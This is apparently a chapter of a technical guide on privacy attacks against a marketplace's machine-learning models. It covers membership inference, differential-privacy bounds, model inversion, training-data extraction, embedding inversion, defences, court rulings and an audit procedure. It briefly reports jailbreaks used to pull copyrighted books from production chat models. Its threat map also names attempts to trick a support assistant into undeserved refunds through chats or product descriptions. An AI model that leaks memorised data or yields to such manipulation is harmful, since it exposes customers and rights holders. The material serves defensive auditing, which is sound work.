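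The standard attack today is the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It judges each record against its own history:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the target record and half without it.
2. Take each shadow model's confidence *p* in the record's correct label and convert it to the score ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
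3. Fit one bell curve to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores.
4. Query the real model, and divide the height of the "in" curve at its score by the height of the "out" curve.

Suppose the "in" scores have a mean of 4 and the "out" scores a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The real model is 98.9% confident, which gives a score of 4.5. The ratio is

exp(−(4.5 − 4)²/2) / exp(−(4.5 − 2)²/2) = exp(−0.125) / exp(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

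The score is therefore about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training set as if it was not. If half of the attacker's candidates are members, this record has a 95% chance of being a member. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, the chance is 17%.

An "offline" version uses only shadow models trained without the target record, so the attacker can train them once and reuse them for every target record. Carlini and colleagues found it only slightly weaker.

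### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attackers. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but if the training set contains 100,000 customers, only the first attacker can identify any of them with certainty, and it identifies 100.

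A loss-threshold attack, which guesses that an image was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low, was right about 60% of the time against a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain of membership, only 48% were members.

A better measure is the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the loss threshold identified none of the CIFAR-10 members, while LiRA identified 8.4%. This difference is hard to see from the two methods' average accuracies, which were 59.4% and 63.8%. In the worked example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a score of at least 5.09, which 13.8% of members would reach. The score of 4.5 would not count as a detection, despite odds of 20 to 1.

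Many papers report the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member of the training set higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, including those too high to be useful to an attacker.

Even the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate is an average over records, so it can understate the risk to the most vulnerable records. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the average was 4% but the rate for individual records reached 99.9%.

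### The differential-privacy bound

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can achieve in this game. A randomised training method has the guarantee (ε, δ) if, for any two training sets that differ by one record and any set *S* of possible models,

P(model in *S*, with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(model in *S*, without the record) + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Now let *S* be all the models for which the attacker would say "in". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

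TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The derivation makes no assumption about how the attacker decides, so the bound holds however many shadow models the attacker trains. With δ = 0, it gives these limits on the true-positive rate:

| ε | At a false-positive rate of 0.1% | At a false-positive rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0027% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.055% |
| 8 | 298%, so no limit | 3.0% |

At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the bound is above 100%, so it is vacuous. Applying the same argument to the attacker's "out" answers lowers the limit only to 99.97%. Carlini and colleagues had preliminary evidence that training with a vacuous guarantee might still stop their attack, but the owner would be relying on a test result rather than a proof. Lowering ε tightens the bound but usually makes the model less accurate.

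A customer can also use the bound to check a supplier's claimed ε. A true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% implies that ε is at least ln(84), or about 4.4, if δ is negligible. A supplier who claimed ε = 1 for that model would be wrong, unless the result was due to chance.

### Image classifiers

Image classifiers provide the strongest evidence of leakage. On CIFAR-100, Carlini and colleagues identified 27.6% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their classifier labelled every training image correctly but only 60% of new ones, and such *overfitting* makes training images easier to recognise.

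Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack on models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the training images. They then also started training from a pre-trained network.

| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy on new images | CIFAR-10: members identified | CIFAR-100: accuracy on new images | CIFAR-100: members identified |
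|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 10.3% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| The same measures and a pre-trained network | 97.0% | 0.5% | 83.6% | 2.4% |

The false-positive rate is again 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues found that more accurate models leaked more, but the last row shows that an owner can improve both accuracy and privacy. The marketplace's classifier starts from a public network, so that row is the best guide to its risk. The row covers only the marketplace's own photographs, not the images that somebody else used to train the public network.

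These figures also overstate the attack's success, because the attacker chose the decision threshold using the target model's own training data. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold from shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate for the CIFAR-10 model in the second row averaged 0.033%. If 1% of candidates were members, only about two-thirds of the flagged images would be members.

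Unusual images are more exposed to membership inference. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 deliberately mislabelled images to a training set, these were much easier to detect as training data than ordinary images. A photograph that a moderator mislabelled may therefore be more exposed than one labelled correctly.

For most sellers, membership reveals only that they once uploaded a photograph that was probably public anyway. Membership would be more sensitive if the training set consisted of refused listings, or if a hospital had trained the classifier on patients' scans. Sellers also can't run LiRA, because it requires a confidence score and the marketplace shows them only a decision. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks work at low false-positive rates.

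### Language models

Early membership inference attacks on large language models mostly failed. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Apart from computer code, no type of text gave an AUC above 0.6. They attributed the weak results to the huge training sets, training that goes through the data only about once, and the overlap between texts. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared somewhere inside it.

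None of those five attacks trained shadow models, so they might have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and running LiRA. With ordinary training, the highest AUC was 0.699. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members were members, compared with half of all texts in the pool.

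The leak is real, but it gives only weak evidence about whether any single document was in the training data. Training repeatedly on the same data makes the leak worse. Two passes over half the data raised the attack's AUC on one small model from 0.620 to 0.744, and ten passes over the data raised it to 0.797 on another small model. These models were much smaller than current commercial ones, and risk did not rise or fall steadily with size, so nobody can safely extrapolate from these results to commercial models.

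*Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes a new black-box attack but still describes membership signals as hard to isolate because of the scale of the data and the overlap between members and non-members. *AttenMIA* (2026) looks for these signals in the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word affects the processing of the others. The model's owner can inspect these weights, but API customers can't.

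For the marketplace's support assistant, the fine-tuning chats are the main concern, because developers often train on a small fine-tuning set several times. Confirming that a chat was in the set would show that a particular customer had that conversation. However, the attacker must already have the text, nearly word for word. Duan and colleagues found that changing a tiny fraction of the words in a training text made existing attacks confidently classify it as a non-member.

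### Rankers

The evidence on rankers comes mostly from public data about films, music and books. *RecPS* (2025) adapts the offline version of LiRA to score privacy risk in recommenders. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems* that shadow models are less effective against recommenders built on language models because the training data is so large and complex. They report much better results with an attack based on distillation.

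Some of these recommenders receive a shopper's history in the prompt instead of training on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed two attacks that identify whether a given person's history is in the prompt, and concluded that the threat is realistic. Differentially private training would not protect this history, because it never enters the training data.

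Membership in a general ranker's training data reveals little more than that someone shopped at the marketplace. Membership in the training data of a separate ranker for medicines or sex toys would reveal more.

### Fraud scorers

Jebreel and Sánchez also tested a neural network trained on shopping records with 600 features each. LiRA identified 4.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. After stronger measures against overfitting, it identified 0.8% at the same rate, and the network's accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Carlini and colleagues consider this dataset too simple to support general lessons.

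Decision trees can also reveal which records they were trained on. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) attacked tree ensembles trained on census data and other tabular data. It matched LiRA with a single attack model instead of at least 16 shadow models, so an attacker doesn't need much computing power.

The test closest to the marketplace's scorer appears in *Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025), which used public card-payment data. Of the 284,807 payments, 492 were fraudulent, so the researchers kept all the frauds and an equal number of legitimate payments, then trained an XGBoost model on 60% of them. Batches of training payments averaged a membership probability of about 0.81, compared with 0.25 for other batches. Because the test scored whole batches, the result doesn't show that an attacker could identify a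 single payment.

When the training data is balanced this way, an attacker who learns that a payment was in the training set also learns that it has a 50% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 0.17% for a random payment in the full dataset. An owner who balances the training data should therefore reconsider the fraud scorer's low inversion rating in the threat map.

### Tests that measure the date instead

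Outsiders testing a commercial language model don't know its training set, so they often compare old texts, which were probably in it, with texts published after training ended. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that such tests can succeed without measuring membership. Their "blind" classifiers look for dates or telltale words and never query the model.

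| Members and non-members | False-positive rate | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2022 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers from all earlier dates and from March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers from February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Meeus and colleagues designed the comparison in the last row to remove the date difference, and their best attack then did little better than chance. Even a one-month difference showed in the text, with papers from March 2023 about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4 or to contain a formatting term from a conference with a deadline that month.

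The marketplace would make the same mistake if it compared last year's training chats with this month's new ones, which mention different products. Choosing the non-members at random before training avoids this mistake. If that is no longer possible, the tester can repeat the test on a second model trained on entirely different data, a check from *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). If the attack is right 70% of the time on the real model and 62% on the second one, only the extra eight points can come from membership.

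Random selection can still inflate results when every shadow model draws on the same small pool. Jälkö and colleagues point out that if each training set contains half the pool, the sets overlap and the models vary less than they should. In the simplest case, this halves the variance of the scores. With mean scores of 4 and 2 and a true standard deviation of 1, the AUC would appear as 0.98 instead of 0.92. Hayes and colleagues also drew each training set from a pool twice its size, so their figures may be somewhat high.

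### Can a test prove that a work was used?

Authors and artists would like to use membership inference as evidence in copyright cases. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is statistically unsound. To convince a court, an author must show that the test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the work. Measuring this false positive rate would require versions of the model trained without the work, but an outsider does not know the rest of the training set and cannot afford to retrain the model.

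*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. A company accused of training on a photograph could show the court that the same test flags similar photographs it never used.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that these tests can work on language models, but only when they combine results from many documents. Suppose a test labels 52% of paragraphs from the training set as members, and 50% of other paragraphs. The label on one paragraph proves nothing, but 10,000 paragraphs from the training set would receive about 5,200 "member" labels. That is four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected if none of them were in the training set.

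Combining documents overcomes a weak signal, but it also magnifies any bias. If the author's old-fashioned style alone raised the rate from 50% to 52%, the same 10,000 paragraphs would seem to prove that a company had trained on the author's work when it had not. Zhang and colleagues' objection still holds unless the author has comparable texts that were excluded from the training data only by chance.

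An author can prepare for a membership test by planting a *canary*, an artificial record that can be tested for later. For example, the author could write 1,000 random strings, choose one at random to publish with the work, and keep the other 999 private. A model that wasn't trained on the published string would have a one in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all the others. Zhang and colleagues accept tests on special canaries as sound evidence, along with watermarked training data and recovery of the text itself. Because canaries must be planted in advance, they can't help with works that are already online.

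### An audit procedure

A model's owner knows the training set and can retrain at least the smaller models, so an internal audit avoids most of this dispute.

1. **Hold records back at random.** Keep at least 10,000 out of training, from the same dates and sources as the rest. If one customer has many records, keep all of them in or all of them out.
2. **Plant canaries.** Make 1,000, including mislabelled and unusual records, and toss a coin for each to decide whether it goes into training. Use an audit copy of the model if wrong labels could affect real decisions. Report real records separately, because they can be more or less exposed than canaries.
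3. **Train 128 shadow models.** Carlini and colleagues saw little benefit beyond 64, and Hayes and colleagues saw almost none beyond 128. At six minutes per model, the time Carlini and colleagues needed for CIFAR-10, this takes about 13 hours. For the support assistant, repeat only the fine-tuning.
4. **Attack with full scores.** Set the thresholds from the shadow models, then let each shadow model take a turn as the target. Jälkö and colleagues warn that one LiRA threshold for all records gives each record a different false-positive rate. The offline version avoids this by comparing every record with its own "out" curve.
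5. **Calculate confidence intervals.** With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one false alarm, and the true rate could be anywhere up to about 0.6%. With 10,000 non-members and ten false alarms, the 95% interval is 0.05% to 0.18%.
6. **Apply a pass criterion fixed beforehand.** No standard sets one. A workable rule is to pass the model if, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the upper end of the interval for the true-positive rate is below 1% for real records and below 10% for every type of canary. If the attacker identifies 60 of 10,000 members, the interval is about 0.5% to 0.8% and the model passes. If the attacker identifies 90, it is 0.7% to 1.1% and the model fails.

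The 1% limit gives good protection only when members are rare among the people an attacker might suspect. At a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a flagged person is a member 9% of the time if one candidate in 100 is a member, but 91% of the time if half of them are. Where revealing membership is itself damaging, as with a balanced fraud dataset, a limit of 0.3% would be safer.

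If the model fails the audit, its owner should reduce overfitting or train with differential privacy, then run the audit again. Deleting the flagged records is an unreliable fix. Jebreel and Sánchez found that at very low false-positive rates, repeated runs flag quite different records, although the ranking of records by risk is more stable.

If the owner can train a base model only once, the tester needs a different method. The tester creates many candidate canaries, adds a random half of them to the training data, and counts how many candidates the attacker correctly classifies as included or left out. Jälkö and colleagues note that such one-run audits have limited reliability.

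Between audits, the owner can track the ratio of the model's average loss on new records to its average loss on training records. In Jebreel and Sánchez's CIFAR-10 experiments, this ratio fell from 71 to 1.9 and then 1.4 as the attack weakened. Because the ratio is based on averages, one badly exposed customer would hardly change it.

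## Recovering training data from a model

To use membership inference, an attacker must already have the record. An attacker who reconstructs data learns something new, but researchers use "model inversion" and "reconstruction" for results that differ a great deal:

- **Features typical of a class**, such as what a "weapon" looks like to the marketplace's image classifier.
- **A hidden attribute of a known person**, such as the age of a shopper whose other details the attacker already has.
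- **An actual training record**, such as a customer's chat, word for word.

Only a recovered record shows that the model stored that record.

### Searching for a face

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced model inversion in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), where they inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that recommends doses of a blood thinner. A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied the idea to face recognition. Their attacker knows a person's name *y* and searches for the image *x* that the model most confidently gives that name:

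max over *x* of *P*(*y* | *x*)

The attacker starts from a plain image and repeatedly uses the gradient to change the pixels so that the model's confidence rises. This is targeted evasion without a limit on the size of the change.

Suppose a tiny recogniser takes three pixels as input and scores "Ana" as 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0·*x*₃. Starting from mid-grey (0.5), the search turns the first pixel white (1) and the second black (0), and leaves the third grey. Ana's photograph might have had the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The search recovers what distinguishes Ana from other people, but nothing about the third pixel, because that pixel doesn't affect the score.

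On a deep network, this search often ends in a meaningless pattern that still gets high confidence. Newer attacks therefore search only among realistic faces. They use a generator *G*, trained on public photographs, which turns a list of numbers *w* into a face:

min over *w* of [ −log *P*(*y* | *G*(*w*)) + λ*L*(*w*) ]

The first term favours faces that the target model recognises as *y*, *L* penalises unrealistic ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. *DiffMI* (2025) guides the search with a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, and doesn't train anything specifically for the target model.

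A generator like this would produce a sharp, believable face even if the target model leaked nothing, so realism is not evidence of a leak. Researchers usually check the result with a second recogniser trained on the same private photographs, and count the attack as a success if it identifies the target person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found this check unreliable, because features that fool the first recogniser often fool the second too. In their tests, three evaluation models accepted between 74% and 98% of reconstructions that did not resemble the target person, but fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of the wrong people.

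Ho and colleagues propose a multimodal language model as a more independent judge. It can also make mistakes, so people should check a sample of its judgments. To claim that an attack recovered an actual training photograph, a tester also needs a match in pose, lighting and background, which can't be determined from a name alone.

If the marketplace began to verify sellers by their faces, the inversion entry for its image models would need a new rating.

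### A missing field in a payment record

In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to fill in the rest. Suppose an attacker knows everything about a shopper's payment, including that the cardholder later disputed it, except whether the card was prepaid. In this invented example, 20% of similar payments use prepaid cards. The attacker submits both versions to the fraud scorer, which returns 0.6 for a prepaid card and 0.3 for an ordinary one. If the score is a fair estimate of the chance of a dispute, the probability that the card was prepaid is

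(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 33%

The model has raised the attacker's estimate from 20% to 33%. But it would do the same for a shopper who was never in the training data, because it has learned that disputes are more common with prepaid cards. Deleting this shopper's record would hardly change the estimate.

To measure how much a model leaks about its training records in particular, a tester should run the attack on those records and on similar ones held out of training. Suppose the attacker guesses correctly for 74% of the training records and 71% of the held-out ones, and always guessing the more common answer would be correct 70% of the time. Of the four percentage points above that baseline, one comes from general patterns and three come from the training records. Differential privacy can reduce the three-point gap, but it doesn't hide patterns that hold across the population.

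Published attacks often revealed little that an attacker couldn't infer without the model. Jayaraman and Evans, in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), found that earlier attribute inference methods revealed no more than an attacker could infer from population data alone.

The marketplace's checkout leaks even less. With a blocking threshold of 0.8, it would approve both versions of the payment, and the attacker would learn nothing. An employee who can see the scores is a more realistic attacker.

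### One purchase that moves several lists

*"You Might Also Like:" Privacy Risks of Collaborative Filtering* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that an attacker can infer purchases from a ranker's output without attacking the model's parameters. The attacker knows a few of a person's purchases, perhaps from public reviews, and watches the public "also bought" lists for those products. If a new product rises on several of these lists at about the same time, the person has probably bought it.

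Suppose Ana has reviewed four obscure products, and the attacker checks their lists every day for a book about divorce:

| Product Ana reviewed | Shoppers who also bought the book, Monday | Tuesday | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 2 | 3 | Rises from 9th to 6th |
| Bird feeder | 1 | 2 | Enters the list |
| Chess clock | 3 | 4 | Rises from 5th to 3rd |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | None |

A stranger who owned only the kettle would have moved one list. If each list had a 5% chance of moving on any given day for unrelated reasons, and the lists moved independently, at least three of the four would move on the same day about once in 2,000 days.

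An attacker who watched 2,000 sensitive products would still expect about one such coincidence every day, so a single one is not conclusive. The attack works best when the attacker already suspects a particular purchase, or knows enough of the person's other purchases to require a match on many lists. The marketplace can weaken the attack by updating the lists weekly, so that many shoppers' purchases enter them together, and by leaving out sensitive products and pairs of products with only a few shared buyers.

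### Photographs from image generators

A generative model can output a record from its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) is the best-known evidence of this for image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. If repeated runs from different noise produce nearly the same picture, the model has probably memorised it, and a comparison with the training set can confirm this.

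*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the attack recovered 1,280 different training images from models trained on CIFAR-10, about 2.6% of the 50,000 in the set. The researchers had a searchable copy of the training data and several models trained on different parts of it, which an outsider would rarely have. For Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, they concentrated on captions of heavily duplicated images, so the results don't measure the risk for an ordinary photograph. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) attributes "over a thousand" recovered examples to text-to-image models, but that number fits the CIFAR-10 result.

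*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes a similarly strong attack that needs far less computing. Webster also recovered images from newer systems, including Midjourney v4.

### Verbatim text and its probability

A language model has *memorised* a text if its parameters encode that particular text. *Extraction* means getting the model to output it. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it outputs exactly the next 50 (about 38 words).

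A single yes or no hides a lot, because software usually picks each token partly at random. *Probabilistic extraction* instead multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If every token has a probability of 90%, *p* is about 0.5%, or one success in 200 tries. At 99% per token, it is about 61%. A tester who has the parameters can calculate *p* without generating any text.

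Early studies counted complete passages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim sequences from a language model in 2021, some of them rare and sensitive. Later work found that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a text appears in the training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards, including one passage of just over 4,000 characters.

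In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the share of the book covered by at least one recoverable passage.

| Model | Book | Share with *p* of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
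| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most books, including *Sandman Slim*. It had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection, but almost all of a few books.

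The tester keeps supplying real text from the book, so these shares don't mean a reader could obtain it. For *Harry Potter*, though, the researchers also generated nearly all 304 pages from a few opening words. The generated text's similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Books from production models

Commercial models have safeguards that open ones lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short opening and counted a passage only if at least 100 words matched almost exactly and in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

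| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, words | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The table's results can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and the researchers mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Extraction failed at the first step for a novel published after the models' training, as expected. The companies have released many newer models since, so the study is better evidence that safeguards can fail than a guide to the current risk.

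### Memorised or merely predictable

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned production models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026) replied in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the measure counts matches of only five words, which a good model can produce by chance or from hints in the prompt. Cooper also pointed out that nobody had run the same test on books published after the models were trained.

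The breakdown by Liu and colleagues partly supports the objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the matched words lay in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. But the long matches are hard to dismiss. One exceeded 460 words, and for *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book. The fine-tuning evidently brought out memorised text, but the headline figure doesn't measure how much. Cooper co-authored both book studies above, which use stricter measures, and so has an interest in the dispute.

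Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a general solution, which is to compare each training passage with similar passages that the model never trained on. If *N* is the number of these controls and *m* is how many of them score at least as high as the training passage, the *p*-value is

(1 + *m*) / (*N* + 1)

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, the result is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. A tester who claims memorisation only when the result is below 1% would wrongly claim it for at most 1% of passages the model had never seen, provided the controls are comparable.

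The length of the continuation strongly affects this comparison. When OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia articles by ten tokens, it was right for 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

The same study distinguishes what a model has memorised from what an attacker could extract. Using a newer book by the same author for comparison, it found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. Some of the remaining memorised text was so unlikely to be generated that an attacker would need more than 10²⁰ tries.

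Exact matching can also miss a leak. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that the model would never output exactly, but would output about 86% of the time with at most five tokens changed.

For the support assistant, what it has memorised from customers' chats is more pressing. The 50-token rule doesn't suit personal data, which is often short. A ten-digit phone number is only a few tokens long, but the chance of guessing it is one in 10 billion. Suppose the fine-tuned assistant gives a customer's real number in 1% of replies and scattered wrong numbers in the rest. After 1,000 replies, the real number has appeared about ten times and hardly any wrong one has appeared twice, so the attacker can tell which is right. If each try takes 20 cents' worth of effort, the attack costs €200, which might deter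 a curious acquaintance but not a stalker. The tester should plant invented customers with random phone numbers in an audit copy and try to recover the numbers.

### Chats stored as embeddings

An organisation can also leak text that no model has memorised. If the support assistant searches past chats, its index probably stores each one as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that the original text can often be recovered from these harmless-looking numbers.

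One attack trains a model to guess a text from its embedding, then corrects the guess. Suppose the stored embedding, shortened to two numbers, is (0.6, 0.8). The first guess, "refund for my order", has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a similarity of 0.96 to the stored one. The attacker's model takes the guess and both embeddings as input and produces "refund for my late order", whose embedding is (0.62, 0.78), with a similarity of 0.996. The attacker repeats the correction until the similarity stops rising.

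The attacker needs a copy of the index and must be able to run the same embedding model, which may be public. The marketplace should therefore protect the index as carefully as the chats, and delete a chat's embedding whenever it deletes the chat.

### Deduplication, filters and private training

Deduplication removes the repeated examples that models memorise most easily. *Responsible Diffusion* reports that deduplication reduces memorisation in image generators, but Webster found that systems trained on deduplicated data still reproduced some images largely intact. A marketplace's data would be full of difficult cases, such as 500 photographs of one phone case in different patterns, which aren't duplicates but show nearly the same picture.

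An output filter compares each reply with protected text and blocks a match. It can work on a model already in use, but a filter for exact matches misses a passage with a few words changed. It also offers no protection against someone who has the model's parameters. To block leaked chats, the filter would need its own list of their contents, which is another store of personal data to protect.

Differentially private training limits memorisation itself. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), an open language model with one billion parameters, this way from the start. Its guarantee covers a single sequence of training text, not all the text about a person. If the guarantee for one sequence is ε = 1, a customer whose details appear in ten sequences gets a weaker guarantee of ε = 10. The limit on how much that customer's data can change the probability of any outcome rises from a factor of 2.7 to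 about 22,000. An owner who fine-tunes a model on customer chats should therefore set the guarantee per customer. For the same reason, private training does little to stop a model from memorising a song that appears on thousands of websites, unless the developer also removes the duplicates.

### What regulators and courts have said

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, stated in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

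The question in copyright law is whether the model contains a copy of a work. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, a German music rights society. GEMA argued that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of song lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court held that both the memorisation in the model and the output infringed copyright.

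OpenAI relied on the exception that allows text and data mining. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court rejected this argument because memorised lyrics serve no continuing mining purpose and amount to a lasting reproduction. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court also made providers responsible for preventing further infringements, although they can't easily remove data from a trained model.

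The ruling concerns nine songs. It was not final, and OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court also referred to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was to clarify the same questions of interpretation.

US law may take a different route. In two early decisions, judges found that training can be fair use, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that US courts will treat a model as a copy of a work only if people can easily extract the work from it. They call this likely result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits.

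Under that approach, a passage that takes 10²⁰ tries to extract would not count as a copy. The Munich case doesn't settle the question, because simple queries were enough to extract the lyrics. A threat map should therefore record separately what a model has memorised, what a tester recovered, and how many tries it took. An unsuccessful test is useful evidence under the Board's opinion, but it shows only that the methods tried did not work.

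## Choosing defences and completing the map

The marketplace can now fill in all sixteen pairs of model and attack. The table assumes that sellers and shoppers see decisions, lists and text but no scores, and that the support assistant can issue refunds. The evidence column uses the three ATLAS levels for each kind of model, labelled "laboratory" (feasible), "deployed system" (demonstrated) and "incident" (realized). The ratings follow the rule given earlier, but those without a worked example are estimates that the marketplace should replace with its own figures.

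| Model and attack | Access needed | Likely attacker | Evidence | First test | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image: evasion | Upload page | Seller of forbidden goods | Deployed system | Upload cropped, overlaid and slightly altered photographs of forbidden items | High |
| Image: poisoning | Photographs that enter training | The same seller, planning ahead | Laboratory | Count the training photographs from each seller | Medium |
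| Image: extraction | Upload page, many accounts | Rival marketplace | Laboratory | Train a substitute on 1,000 upload decisions and compare it with a baseline | Low |
| Image: inversion | Scores, which only staff see | Employee or contractor | Laboratory | Compare losses on training and held-out photographs | Low |
| Support: evasion | Chat, or a product description | Dishonest customer or seller | Deployed system | Try to get an undeserved refund by both routes | High |
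| Support: poisoning | Chats reused for fine-tuning | Customer or seller with several accounts | Incident | Trace the source of every fine-tuning chat | Medium |
| Support: extraction | Chat, many accounts | Rival marketplace | Incident, by the providers' own account | Price 50,000 replies under the present account limits | Medium |
| Support: inversion | Chat | Someone seeking a customer's details | Deployed system | Plant invented customers in an audit copy and try to recover their phone numbers | Medium |
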